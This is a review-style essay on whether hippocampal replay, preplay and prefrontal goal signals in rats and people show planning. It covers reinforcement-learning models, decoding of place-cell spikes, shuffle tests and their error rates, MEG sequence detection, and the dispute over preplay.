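# Hippocampal replay, preplay and prefrontal goal signals as evidence of planning, in brains and in artificial networks

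## What planning is and which brain signals might show it

Planning is using a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. A person plans when comparing two routes across a city before leaving the house. It is harder to establish whether rats do anything similar. Much of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain that supports memory for places and events. While a rat is moving, many cells there fire only when it is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, the same cells can fire in rapid succession, in an order that traces a path it is not currently running. Neuroscientists call this replay. Sometimes the path is one the rat is about to take, and some researchers interpret these events as the rat considering its options. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can also signal where the animal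 is heading.

Those recordings fall well short of showing planning. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as an unobservable internal process that researchers mostly infer by fitting models to people's choices. It also points out that a sequence of N decisions with K options at each has K to the power N possible courses. Ten three-way junctions already give 59,049 routes. Any real planner must therefore skip most of them, so a brain that considers only one or two paths before moving may still be planning.

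Behaviour is the natural place to look first. The trouble is that two cheaper mechanisms can produce much of the same behaviour.

### Three ways to choose a door

Suppose a start box has three doors. The short door leads in three steps to a box of chocolate, the long door leads to the same box by a winding corridor of six steps, and the grain door leads in three steps to a box of plain grain. Suppose also that the rat values chocolate at 10 and grain at 4, and that each step of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by a tenth. The short door is then worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, the long door 5.3 and the grain door 2.9, and a trained rat takes the short door.

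A planner stores where each single move leads and what reward lies at each spot. At the start box, it chains these facts into paths and adds up the rewards along each one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the computational study of learning from reward, call this a model-based method.

A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action is, learned from past outcomes and used without working out consequences. The standard ("model-free") way to learn one is temporal-difference learning. After each step from a place s to a place s′, the stored value V(s) moves a little towards what the step has just revealed:

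V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received, γ is the discount (0.9 in the maze) and α sets the speed of learning. After enough runs, the short door has a value of 7.3. This value contains no information about the chocolate that produced it.

The successor representation lies between the two. It is a stored prediction of which states usually follow the present one (a state, in the maze, is simply a place). For each pair of places it holds M(s,s′), the number of future visits to s′ that the animal can expect when starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The worth of each place sits in a separate list, R, and value comes from multiplying the two and summing:

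V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

The entry for the chocolate box is 0.729 for the short door and 0.531 for the long door. Multiplying each by 10 gives the same values as before, without stepping through either corridor.

All three systems pick the same door as long as nothing changes, but two changes can distinguish them. In the first, the experimenter feeds the rat chocolate somewhere else and then makes the rat ill, so that chocolate loses all its value. In the second, chocolate keeps its value, but a barrier closes the far end of the short corridor. The experimenter puts the rat down beside the barrier, lets it discover that the way is blocked, and carries it back to the start. The table gives the value each system assigns to the short, long and grain doors on the first choice after each change.

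| System | Chocolate worthless | Short corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0, 0, 2.9: takes the grain door | 0, 5.3, 2.9: takes the long door |
| Cached values | 7.3, 5.3, 2.9: takes the short door | 7.3, 5.3, 2.9: takes the short door |
| Successor representation | 0, 0, 2.9: takes the grain door | 7.3, 5.3, 2.9: takes the short door |

In each case, the planner needs only one new fact, which it can use from anywhere in the maze. A rat relying on cached values has to update them through new runs. It must walk down the short corridor and find the outcome worse than expected. In the simplest version of the learning rule, the correction moves back only one place per run, so it takes several runs to reach the door. When the chocolate is bad, the rat would then turn to the long door, which leads to the same bad chocolate, and would have to unlearn that door's value too.

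The successor representation can handle the bad chocolate because only one entry in the list of worths has to change. It fails with the barrier because the stored prediction changes beside the barrier, but the predictions for places nearer the start still lead to the chocolate box. Those stay wrong until the rat has run from the start into the barrier. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in small grid mazes. They found that an agent with a learned successor representation went straight to a newly placed reward but walked up to a new barrier. They tried a wide range of settings, and none let a system that failed a test pass it. They also note that the stored predictions depend on how the animal usually behaves, so the system can fail even after a change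 of reward if the change calls for turns the animal seldom made.

Researchers have long used both changes as tests. The first is outcome devaluation, whose usual form is described in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray. The experimenter devalues the food, by feeding the rats their fill of it or by pairing it with illness, and then counts lever presses while delivering no food, so that the rats cannot learn anything new about the outcome during the test. Moderately trained rats press less. Extensively trained rats keep pressing, as expected if they rely on cached values, although they remain sensitive to devaluation if the task offers two actions for two different foods. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal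 cortex, abolishes this sensitivity even after moderate training.

Daw and colleagues model planning as a search through a tree of possible futures, and they took sensitivity to devaluation as the mark of it. As the table above shows, this sensitivity rules out only cached values, because an agent using the successor representation is sensitive to devaluation too. Much of the classic behavioural evidence for planning in animals has this weakness.

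Detour tests, in which a barrier closes a familiar route, are more telling, but the evidence from them is mixed. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran a version without a maze. People learned chains of states that ended in reward, and then learned of a change partway along without going back to the beginning. People adjusted well when the rewards had swapped places and less well when the links between states had changed. Pure planning predicts no difference between the two cases, while a pure successor representation predicts no adjustment to the changed links. People did adjust somewhat to the changed links, so a mixture of planning and a successor representation fits best.

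de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, put nine rats in a maze of 100 removable floor sections and 18 people in a virtual copy of it. The layout changed 25 times, with ten runs on each layout. Of three simulated learners, the one with a successor representation gave the best account of behaviour on 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's. The planning agent reached the goal more often than either species in the first runs on a new layout, though the people's early paths did share some features with it. A ranking of three algorithms cannot show which one a brain runs, and it leaves mixtures open. But the result does take the force out of one common inference. A rat that finds a good way round after a few attempts has done nothing that a successor representation, corrected by those attempts, could not also do.

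The remaining test is the rat's first choice after it has met the barrier only locally. Even this test is inconclusive, because Russek and colleagues describe a variant in which replayed experience corrects the stored predictions during rest, before the rat is back at the start. The rat would then pass without working anything out at the moment of choice. Behaviour alone cannot show when the computation took place, which is a large part of why researchers record from the brain.

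### The signals

Place cells are hippocampal neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular region of space, called the cell's place field. By recording enough of them, an experimenter can work out where a moving rat is. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, argue that place cells encode something like a successor representation, a stored summary of the places the animal is likely to visit from its current location. This would make their firing predictive without any planning. A sequence of firing that represents places one after another is more suggestive of planning, because a planner would have to step through a path, while an animal relying on a stored summary would not need to.

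Replay is a time-compressed sequence of place-cell firing that traces a path while the animal is still or asleep. Most of these sequences occur during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast hippocampal activity (140–250 Hz in rats) that come mainly during rest and sleep. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that a replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about twenty times faster than the rat did. Replay is less closely tied to ripples than many accounts assume. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports replay in rats with no ripple present, so a search confined to ripples will miss some of it.

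Forward replay follows the order in which the rat ran the path, and reverse replay follows the opposite order. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recount that, on a simple track, reverse replay tended to occur when rats stopped for food at the end and forward replay when they were about to set off. This suggested that reverse replay was for learning from what had just happened and forward replay was for planning. Later recordings have made this distinction less clear. Replay can also represent places far from the animal or in a different enclosure.

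Theta sweeps occur in a different hippocampal state from replay. While a rat moves, electrical activity in its hippocampus oscillates 6 to 12 times a second, which is called the theta rhythm. Within a single cycle, place cells can fire in a sequence that runs from near the animal to places ahead or towards a goal. These sweeps sometimes occur when a rat hesitates at a junction. They resemble forward replay, and both could serve planning, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think it is still unclear whether they differ in function.

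A planner needs a destination as well as a map. Researchers look for signs of the destination in the prefrontal cortex because the lesion results above tie this region to behaviour that depends on the current value of an outcome. They look for a goal signal, meaning activity that identifies the destination and that present position, movement, cue or expected reward alone cannot explain. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, found a candidate in rats that ran the same maze under different arrangements of goals. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the arrangements both when the rats were running and when they were standing still.

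"Preplay" has two meanings. Loosely, it means any sequence that comes before a run. *What is memory?* (2016) uses it this way, for forward sequences that precede a journey on a familiar maze. In the strict sense, which *Is there a pilot in the brain?* (2015) follows, the animal has not yet experienced the place, and the firing order matches the one in which the cells will later fire there. From here on, "preplay" has only the strict sense, and "forward replay" means a sequence for a known path that occurs before the rat sets off. The distinction matters because forward replay can draw on a map the rat has learned, whereas preplay occurs before the rat has such a map to plan with.

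### Six questions for a claim of planning

A recording of any of these signals supports a claim of planning only as far as it can answer the following.

1. Is the sequence more than chance? When dozens of cells fire within a fifth of a second, some bursts will resemble the short corridor by luck. Researchers therefore estimate the path from the spikes and compare the result with scrambled versions of the same data.

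2. Is it more than structure that was already there? Cells may tend to fire in certain orders before the rat has ever seen the maze. A match with the short corridor could then reflect the wiring of the hippocampus, with nothing learned about corridors.

3. Does it relate to the next choice, trial by trial? Take a rat that uses the short door on 80% of runs and replays the short corridor in 80% of pauses. Replay and choice will agree on 68% of trials even if neither has anything to do with the other. The relation also need not be a match, since a planner may trace a path and reject it. The experimenter has to say beforehand which relation would count.

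4. Does it follow the goal and changes in the map? This carries the devaluation and detour tests over to the neurons. Once chocolate is worthless or the barrier is up, activity that serves planning should reflect the change before the rat has practised the new route.

5. Does altering it alter choice in the way its content predicts? Suppressing every ripple removes a great deal besides one path. The sharper experiment would change only the activity for the long corridor, in a maze where the short one is shut, and see whether choices of the long door change accordingly.

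6. Are rival functions excluded? The same sequence could strengthen a memory, or update cached values and successor predictions for use tomorrow. Both would improve the rat's choices in the end, so better choices alone cannot show that the rat was planning when it stood at the doors.

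## Reading a path from spikes and testing it against chance

The first of the six questions is whether a burst of spikes traces a path or only resembles one. When a rat is running, researchers can check any reading of its place cells against video of where it is. They have no such check when the rat is sitting still, so the evidence is only as reliable as the procedure that turns spikes into places and places into a path.

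Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) describe that procedure in full in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They recorded from four rats searching for chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells in its floor. Each rat carried 40 tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that let researchers tell neighbouring cells apart. The tetrodes detected between 103 and 250 active hippocampal cells per session.

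### From spikes to places

They first mapped each cell's place field by splitting the floor into 2 cm squares and dividing the number of spikes the cell fired in each square by the time the rat had spent there. They used only periods when the rat was moving faster than 5 cm a second, because spikes fired while it was still may belong to replay and would blur the map.

Next they looked for candidate events in periods when the rat was moving slower than 5 cm a second. They added up the spikes of all the cells in each millisecond, smoothed the total, and took any peak more than three standard deviations above the average as a candidate. They dropped candidates shorter than 50 milliseconds or longer than two seconds, and those in which fewer than a tenth of the cells fired. Other groups search for ripples instead, as Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe.

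Then comes the decoding. The experimenter cuts each candidate into short time bins and, for each bin, calculates how probable every place is, given the spikes:

P(x|n) ∝ P(x) × Πᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

Here x is a place, nᵢ is the number of spikes from cell i in the bin, and n is the list of these counts for all the cells. The bin lasts τ seconds. fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at place x, which comes from the map from the first step. P(x) is the prior, the probability of place x before considering the spikes. Π multiplies across all the cells and Σ adds across them. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to one over all the places.

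The formula treats each cell as a Poisson process, whose spikes arrive at random around an average rate. At place x, cell i should fire an average of τfᵢ(x) spikes in the bin, and the probability of exactly nᵢ spikes is (τfᵢ(x))^nᵢ exp(−τfᵢ(x)) / nᵢ!. If the cells fire independently of one another at any given place, the probability of all their spike counts together is the product of these probabilities. The factors τ^nᵢ and nᵢ! are the same for every place, so they cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1 across places.

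Suppose there are two places, A and B, and two cells. The first cell fires at 20 Hz (spikes per second) in A and 2 Hz in B, and the second does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond bin, the first cell fires once and the second doesn't fire. With equal priors, A scores 20 × exp(−0.02 × 22) and B scores 2 × exp(−0.02 × 22). The exponential terms are equal because the two rates add up to 22 in both places. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 for A, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the cells' combined rate were much higher in A than in B, the exponential term would lower A's score relative to B's, because so few spikes would be less likely in A.

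Real recordings include a hundred or more cells, and in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena the choice is among 10,000 squares, but the small example shows how the method can mislead. The probabilities always add up to one over the places on the list, so if the spike belonged to a memory of some other room, the method would still give A a probability of 0.91. A prior of 10 to 1 in favour of B would bring the odds back to even, so researchers usually give every place the same prior. Place cells also often fire several spikes in quick succession, and two spikes from the first cell would raise the odds to 100 to 1, even if the second was just part of the same burst.

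Firing rates, as well as firing order, affect the result. *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay* (2022) examined how a cell's firing rate on a track relates to its rate in replay, in rats that knew two tracks. To control for this effect, the researchers randomised the cells' overall firing rates, either on the track or during the candidate events, and selected the replays again. The relation between track and replay rates held under both controls.

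### From places to a path

A sequence of decoded positions must meet further criteria to count as a path. Pfeiffer and Foster decoded position in windows of 20 milliseconds, each starting 5 milliseconds after the last. Neighbouring windows overlap by three-quarters, so the decoded position tends to move smoothly whatever the cells are doing. For each candidate, they kept the longest run of windows in which the most probable position never jumped 20 cm or more, and required at least ten steps and 40 cm from start to end. The 2,028 candidates that passed, which they called trajectory events, lasted 104 milliseconds on average and covered up to two metres.

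On a narrow track, researchers more often give each event a score. One method finds the straight line that collects the most probability on a plot of position against time. Another calculates the correlation between time and decoded position, weighted by probability. A third skips decoding and correlates the order in which the cells fired with the order of their place fields along the track.

To interpret any of these scores, experimenters need to know how high it would be by chance. They therefore scramble the data, score the result in the same way, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. An event usually counts as replay if it scores higher than 95% of its scrambled versions. The explanations this test rules out depend on which patterns in the data the scrambling destroyed.

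Shuffling cell identity reassigns the place fields among the cells without changing the spike timing or the set of fields. If an event passes this test, spike timing and the set of fields alone are unlikely to explain its path. A looser version reassigns spikes one at a time, which spreads a single cell's burst over several cells. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that this makes the test too easy to pass, because it treats spikes as independent when they are not.

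Shuffling place-field position shifts each cell's field by a random distance. On a track, any part of a field that passes one end wraps around to the other. Each cell keeps its bursts of spikes and the size of its field, so the shuffle controls for the chance that a few very active cells with broad fields would have appeared to trace a path wherever their fields were.

Shuffling time order rearranges an event's decoded time bins without changing their contents. The shuffled event represents the same places for the same amount of time, so an event that passes the test has an order as well as a set of places. But neighbouring bins in real data resemble each other, if only because one cell's burst can span several of them. The shuffle removes that resemblance too, so almost any slow drift in the decoded position will look significant.

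Pfeiffer and Foster applied the first two shuffles 5,000 times each to every trajectory event. No event had a probability above 0.02, so at most 99 of an event's 5,000 scrambled versions under either shuffle still met the criteria for a path. Their 2,028 events came from somewhere between 4,600 and 8,000 candidates. If 2% of the candidates had passed by chance, that would be at most about 160 events, so chance could explain only a small share of the 2,028.

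### How often the test is wrong

A threshold of 5% should let through 5% of meaningless bursts. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, using recordings from five rats that ran on two new tracks and rested before and afterwards. They made meaningless data by shuffling cell identity, then applied a common test that uses the weighted correlation and two other shuffles. For each track, 7.5% of the shuffled events from the running sessions passed, as did 8.7% of those from the rest afterwards. To bring these rates down to 5%, they had to tighten the threshold to 3.2% for running and 2.8% for rest.

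Correlating firing order using every spike gave an error rate of about 17%. Using one spike per cell brought it close to 5%, as one would expect if bursts were the problem. Of the four shuffles compared, rearranging the time bins did worst when used alone, but it is still useful in addition to another shuffle. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* (2017) concerns claims that place cells replay in step with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. In that study, adding a temporal shuffle to a spatial one reduced spurious findings more than any other change.

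Takigawa and colleagues also found an independent check on the events that passed. Many place cells have fields on both tracks but fire at different rates on each, so one can ignore the order of the spikes and calculate which track the overall activity fits better. If the order of spikes in an event fits track 1, its overall activity should fit track 1 as well. The two measures agreed more closely as the threshold became stricter in real data, but not in scrambled data.

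This check helps determine whether to require a ripple. Studies that require one have set its minimum strength anywhere from two to seven standard deviations above baseline. During the rest after running, events with ripples weaker than five standard deviations showed almost no agreement between order and overall activity, however strict the threshold. Events from the running sessions showed some agreement even when the ripple was weakest. A minimum ripple strength is therefore worth requiring during the later rest but unnecessary while the rat is awake on the track.

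A burst can match either of two tracks, so even with the error rate held at 5% per track, about 10% of meaningless bursts pass. In the running sessions, 35% of candidates passed the two-shuffle test at that setting. If meaningless candidates passed at the 10% rate, they would make up as much as a fifth of the events labelled replay. These false positives do little to weaken the claim that replay exists, but they are a more serious problem when a researcher compares individual replays with individual choices, because they dilute any relation between the two.

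### Decoders that allow for pauses and jumps

Fitting a straight line assumes that the represented position moves at constant speed. If the position pauses at a junction, or runs up one arm of a maze and turns back, the line will fit badly and the event may fail the test. In *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) replaced the line with a state-space model, which estimates at every moment the position that the cells represent and how that position is changing.

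The model has three patterns of movement. In the stationary pattern, the position stays the same. In the continuous pattern, it moves nearby, at speeds up to about 25 metres a second. In the fragmented pattern, it can go anywhere on the track with equal probability, which explicitly defines disorder. Time advances in steps of 2 milliseconds. At each step, a pattern has a 0.98 probability of continuing, so it lasts 50 steps on average, or 100 milliseconds, which is roughly the length of a ripple.

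At each step, the calculation predicts the next position from the last one under each pattern, then multiplies the prediction by the evidence from the new spikes. In the two-place example, the probability of A was 0.91 after the first bin. If the next bin is empty, decoding it by itself gives A a probability of 0.5. Under the stationary pattern, the probability stays at 0.91, because the position cannot have changed. If the next bin instead contains another spike from the first cell, that spike is about 1.7 times as likely under the stationary pattern as under the fragmented one, so the probability of the stationary pattern rises. Carrying evidence forward in this way lets the model work with such short bins, most of which contain few spikes. A second pass, backwards through the event, adds the evidence from later spikes.

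Denovellis and colleagues applied the model to 25,844 ripples from ten rats on a W-shaped track. They labelled a moment with a pattern, or with a mixture of two, when its probability reached 0.80. By this measure, 86% of ripples contained spatially coherent activity at some point, meaning activity that stood still or moved without large jumps. Only 17% contained the fast continuous movement that earlier studies had looked for. The most common kind of event moved at less than a metre a second and lasted about 73 milliseconds, so it covered 7 cm at most. Such an event may well recall a place, but it can hardly be a search through the routes of a maze. The 17% of ripples with fast continuous movement are therefore more relevant to a claim of planning than the 86% with any coherent activity.

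Two shuffles, each run on the same two sessions, tested how much of the 86% could arise without real replay. Scrambling the relation between spikes and position left only 9% of ripples with any label. A gentler shuffle reordered whole runs along the track, which preserved the local structure of the spike trains. After that shuffle, 71% of events in one session and 63% in the other still counted as coherent, compared with 99% and 95% in the real data. The differences are real, but events can easily count as coherent without real replay.

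### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Published estimates of the share of events that contain replay range from a few per cent to nearly all. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, reported one of the lowest. They decoded the whole session in 80-millisecond windows instead of searching for ripples or bursts, and treated as a candidate any period when the animal was still and the decoded position was sharp and changed smoothly. The table compares their figure with the others.

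| Study | What counted as a candidate | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer and Foster | A large burst of spikes | A smooth path of at least 40 cm | 25.3–43.9%, depending on the session |
| Widloski and Foster | At least 100 ms of smoothly changing position | Positions spread out by more than 12 cm | 5.7% |
| Denovellis and colleagues | A ripple, however small | Coherent activity at any moment | 86% |
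| Denovellis and colleagues | A ripple, however small | Fast continuous movement at any moment | 17% |

The laboratory behind the last two rows found spatially continuous activity in about 95% of ripples as rats worked in an eight-arm maze. That study's decoder distinguished only continuous from discontinuous activity, and a decoded position that stayed still counted as continuous.

These percentages were calculated from different sets of events. Widloski and Foster had about 2,650 candidates in an average session, most of which represented a single spot and so failed the test of spread. Their 5.7% comes to roughly 150 replays a session, close to the low end of the 144 to 373 that Pfeiffer and Foster found, although one percentage is at least four times the other. A low percentage therefore does not mean that replay was rare, nor does 95% mean that nearly every ripple contained a route. Anyone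 comparing replay with behaviour, as all these researchers went on to do, first has to check which events were counted.

### Looking for sequences in people

Researchers can record from single human neurons only in a few surgical patients. Most studies of fast replay in people therefore record from outside the head, often with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. MEG tracks changes millisecond by millisecond but cannot isolate individual place cells. Researchers usually use temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) to find sequences in MEG data.

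First, people look at a set of pictures many times while the experimenter trains a classifier to recognise each picture from the pattern across the sensors. (Researchers read variables from artificial networks with similar classifiers, which they call probes.) The people then learn an order, say house, then shoe, then dog. Later, while they rest or think, the classifiers give each picture a probability at every moment. TDLM tests whether a rise for one picture tends to precede a rise for the next by some fixed delay Δ. In a simplified form, the regression is

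pⱼ(t + Δ) = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ(Δ) pᵢ(t) + error

where pᵢ(t) is the classifier's output for picture i at time t, and βᵢⱼ(Δ) measures how well it predicts picture j after the delay. If the β values for house to shoe and shoe to dog exceed those for other pairs, the recording has positive "sequenceness" at that delay. Running the pairs the other way round tests for backward replay. To set a threshold, the experimenter shuffles the picture labels and takes the highest score at any delay.

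The result is a score for a whole stretch of recording, whereas the rat methods give a list of events that can be inspected one by one. This method also assumes that remembering a picture produces a pattern like that of seeing it.

*Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (2021) describes a way to test the method on artificial data. The researchers invented a sensor pattern for each picture, generated noise with some of the statistical properties of brain recordings, and planted sequences in it. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* that such data make the sequences too easy to detect.

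Thirty people learned how ten pictures were linked, then rested in the scanner for eight minutes. In the 21 people whose activity the classifiers could read well enough, they identified the picture being viewed 42% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet the rest period showed no significant replay. The researchers then took a recording of rest from before anyone had seen the pictures, inserted the patterns each person's brain had produced on seeing them, and increased the number of insertions until temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) detected the sequences. TDLM needed about 80 inserted events a minute to pass the lenient threshold and 130 to pass the strict one. In fully artificial data, it needed only 9 and 13.

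One reason for the gap is that the simulated patterns were far easier to tell apart than real ones. Another is that the simulated noise lacked the brain's rhythms, which can raise or lower sequenceness at particular delays. Even the figure of 80 may be too favourable, because a picture remembered at rest probably produces a weaker signal than one seen on a screen.

The rhythms also produce false positives. With no replay planted in the data, sequenceness still varied between people, and some scored higher than others did with 160 planted events a minute. The correlation between sequenceness and memory performance, also measured without replay, rose and fell with the delay the team chose. A researcher who picks the delay after seeing the results could easily find a relation with behaviour that is not there. Detecting a real relation would have taken about 160 participants, even with many planted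 events and a strong link between the number of events and memory. When Kern and colleagues compared rest before and after learning at 30 delays in each direction, three of the 60 tests were significant before correction, the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

Their results do not overturn the positive reports. Earlier studies of rest used other tasks, many of which required people to infer a structure, and the same team had found evidence of replay in these participants as they recalled the pictures. The simulation does mean that a failure to find replay at rest is weak evidence that none occurred. A positive finding is more convincing if the researchers fixed the delay in advance and added artificial sequences to their own participants' recordings to show that the method could detect replay occurring at a plausible rate.

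## Sequences that exist before the experience they match

A burst that passes a shuffle test may still not reflect learning. Its cells may already have tended to fire in that order, and the hippocampus may have used this existing order to represent the path when the rat first ran it.

Experimenters look for planning by recording a hippocampal sequence and checking whether it matches the path the rat takes next. If the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and uses them to represent new paths, the two will match even when the rat foresaw nothing. The main evidence for such a stock is preplay, but neuroscientists still disagree about how common preplay is, and some doubt that it exists.

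### Preplay in mice

*Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (Dragoi and Tonegawa, 2010) first reported such sequences. Mice ran back and forth along a familiar track for food. The researchers then removed a barrier at one end, which opened a new arm and turned the track into an L, and recorded the order in which cells fired as the mice explored the arm. In recordings of the mice's pauses before the barrier was removed, they found every burst in which at least four of the new arm's cells had fired. They correlated the order of firing in these bursts with the order of the cells' place fields along the arm, and compared the result with 200 versions in which they had shuffled the order of the cells.

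In the three mice with enough cells to analyse, 14.2% of the bursts (75 events) matched the new arm in one direction or the other, against a chance level of 3.2%. Most of these do not appear to be replays of the familiar track, because 54 of the 75 had no significant correlation with it and another 12 fitted the new arm better. Some cells had been silent while the mice ran on the familiar track and later had fields on the new arm. On 24 occasions three of these cells fired together in a burst, and 16 times their order matched the arm perfectly. Chance predicts eight matches, because two of the six possible orders (forward and reverse) count as a match.

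In a second experiment, four mice that had never been on a linear track rested in a high-walled box, from which they could not see the track, and then ran on it for the first time. The firing order in 16.1% of the bursts from the box matched the order of the fields on the track. These bursts could not have been plans for a route along the track, because the mice had no way of knowing about it. So although most of the 75 events in the first experiment occurred at the end of the track next to the barrier, they need not mean that the mouse was wondering what lay behind it. Dragoi and Tonegawa suggest that connections between the cells already favour certain orders, and that the cells then use some of these orders on a new track, which may speed up learning.

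Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) reported that rats preplay several new tracks, with a distinct set of sequences for each. They proposed that a new track's sequence is partly selected from a larger existing repertoire. *Ripples Make Waves* (2011), a review of ripples and changes in neural connections, judged the priming of cells that are free to store something new a far more plausible explanation of preplay than forward planning.

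### How a stock of sequences can look like foresight

The numbers in this example are invented. Six cells, A to F, will turn out to have fields in that order along a new corridor. Six cells can fire in 720 orders. An order counts as a match if it differs from ABCDEF, or from its reverse, by at most two non-overlapping swaps of neighbouring cells. Of the 720 orders, 24 match, or one in 30.

If the cells fire in 100 bursts on the night before the run, each in a random order, the chance that at least one burst matches the corridor is about 97%. An experimenter who searches the night's recording after the run will therefore nearly always find a burst that looks like a preview. If the rat had run down another corridor, with the fields in a different order, the same search would have turned up a different burst.

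Counting all the matches and comparing the total with the three or so expected by chance solves this part of the problem. But the comparison assumes that the bursts are independent. Suppose that the rat has only ten orders and repeats each of them ten times. A new corridor then has a 29% chance of resembling at least one of the ten, and when it does, at least ten of the 100 bursts match. A binomial test, which treats the bursts as independent, puts the probability of that outcome at about 0.002. Dragoi and Tonegawa used a binomial test for their percentages, so their tiny probabilities overstate the evidence if mice repeat orders in this way. But they found the effect in all four mice that rested in the box, which makes this kind of luck less likely.

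The larger problem is that even a perfect statistical test could not show that the rat had represented a new corridor before experiencing it. Cells that excite one another may tend to fire in sequence at rest and also to take up neighbouring place fields on the corridor. That alone could make more bursts match the corridor than chance predicts.

### The dispute over whether preplay exists

In 2015 the laboratory that had recorded rats in the 36-well arena reported the opposite result. It recorded many place cells at once, hundreds in all, while rats ran on three new tracks and while they slept before the first run and after the last. Before the first run, the cells fired in many synchronised bursts, but the order of firing was unrelated to the order of their place fields on any of the tracks. Bursts that traced a path appeared only after the rats had some experience of the tracks.

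On some days, after the first track, the team gave the rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. Neurons need these receptors for many of the changes in their connections that underlie learning. The drug prevented path-tracing events from forming for the later tracks. The cells still had place fields, since the researchers could decode the rats' position as they ran, though less accurately. But at rest, the cells did not fire in the order of those fields. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cells merely reuse an existing order for a new track.

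Dragoi and Tonegawa had far fewer cells than the 2015 team, with between 10 and 26 per mouse in the box experiment and six in a typical preplay event. To see whether this explained the disagreement, the 2015 team repeated its analysis with 15 randomly chosen cells. Across 8,310 bursts from the sleep before any run, the median correlation strength was 0.35, against 0.36 in shuffled data. Each burst had two chances to match, because cells fire in a different order when the rat runs the other way. Keeping only the better match for each burst raised the median to 0.44, but it also raised the shuffled median to 0.47. Choosing the better match therefore raised the score by itself, which the team could detect only by applying the same selection to the shuffled data. Dragoi and Tonegawa had instead used a stricter threshold to account for the two directions.

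They had also suggested that several earlier studies missed preplay because some compared cells only in pairs and others had small samples. Neither explanation fits the 2015 study. Supporters of preplay later argued instead that statistical oversights can hide it, and reported robust preplay in two independent datasets.

The newest analysis puts the amount of preplay close to zero. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, point out that the usual scores confuse the speed of an event with its coherence, so that a fast event can count as significant even when the decoded position jumps about. They estimate the two separately, with the equation

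dz = λdt + σdW

Here z is the position that the cells represent, λ is its steady speed along the track, and σ scales the random wandering, dW, added at each moment. Within an event, the position can also switch to standing still or to jumping anywhere on the track. Wu and Wei applied this model to nine recording sessions from four rats. Before the rats had run on the track, fewer than 1% of ripples showed sequential structure lasting around 100 milliseconds.

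That figure does not directly contradict the 14% and 16%, because a handful of cells can fire in the right order without the decoded position moving smoothly. Wu and Wei conclude that activity before experience may be coordinated, but much more weakly than afterwards. They also report that preplay appears in comparisons with shuffled time bins but disappears in comparisons with shuffled cell identities or place fields, so part of the dispute may be due to the choice of shuffle. In tests by Takigawa and colleagues, shuffling time bins was the least reliable method on its own. Yet *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal sequential cell assemblies* (2024) relied on it for one of its main comparisons. That study did add a useful requirement that a sequence match one new track and none of the others. The choice of shuffle cannot explain the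 original result, though, because Dragoi and Tonegawa had shuffled the order of the cells.

### Where ready-made sequences could come from

Sequences may be partly preexisting and partly learned, with different cells contributing to each part. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, recorded 491 place cells in four rats over eight sessions in new environments, with sleep before and after each. One group, mostly fast-firing cells, responded only loosely to place and changed little from the first sleep to the second. Slow-firing cells were more plastic. They developed sharp place fields as the rats explored and took a greater part in ripples afterwards. Both groups contributed to the sequence on a new track.

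This is a reason to check which cells produce a match. A match that comes mostly from the rigid cells could have been there before the rat knew anything about the track, while one that depends on the plastic cells is more likely to reflect learning. A study that samples mostly fast-firing cells might also find more preplay than one that samples mostly slow-firing cells, although nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results.

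Evidence from development also suggests that the brain has a stock of sequences that does not depend on having run many tracks. *Continuous attractors for dynamic memories* cites a study in which preplay appeared very early in life, before the theta rhythm. Young animals have had little chance to learn routes, so their preplay is less likely to be just a replay of older, similar tracks. The shuffle control matters as much in these recordings as in adult ones.

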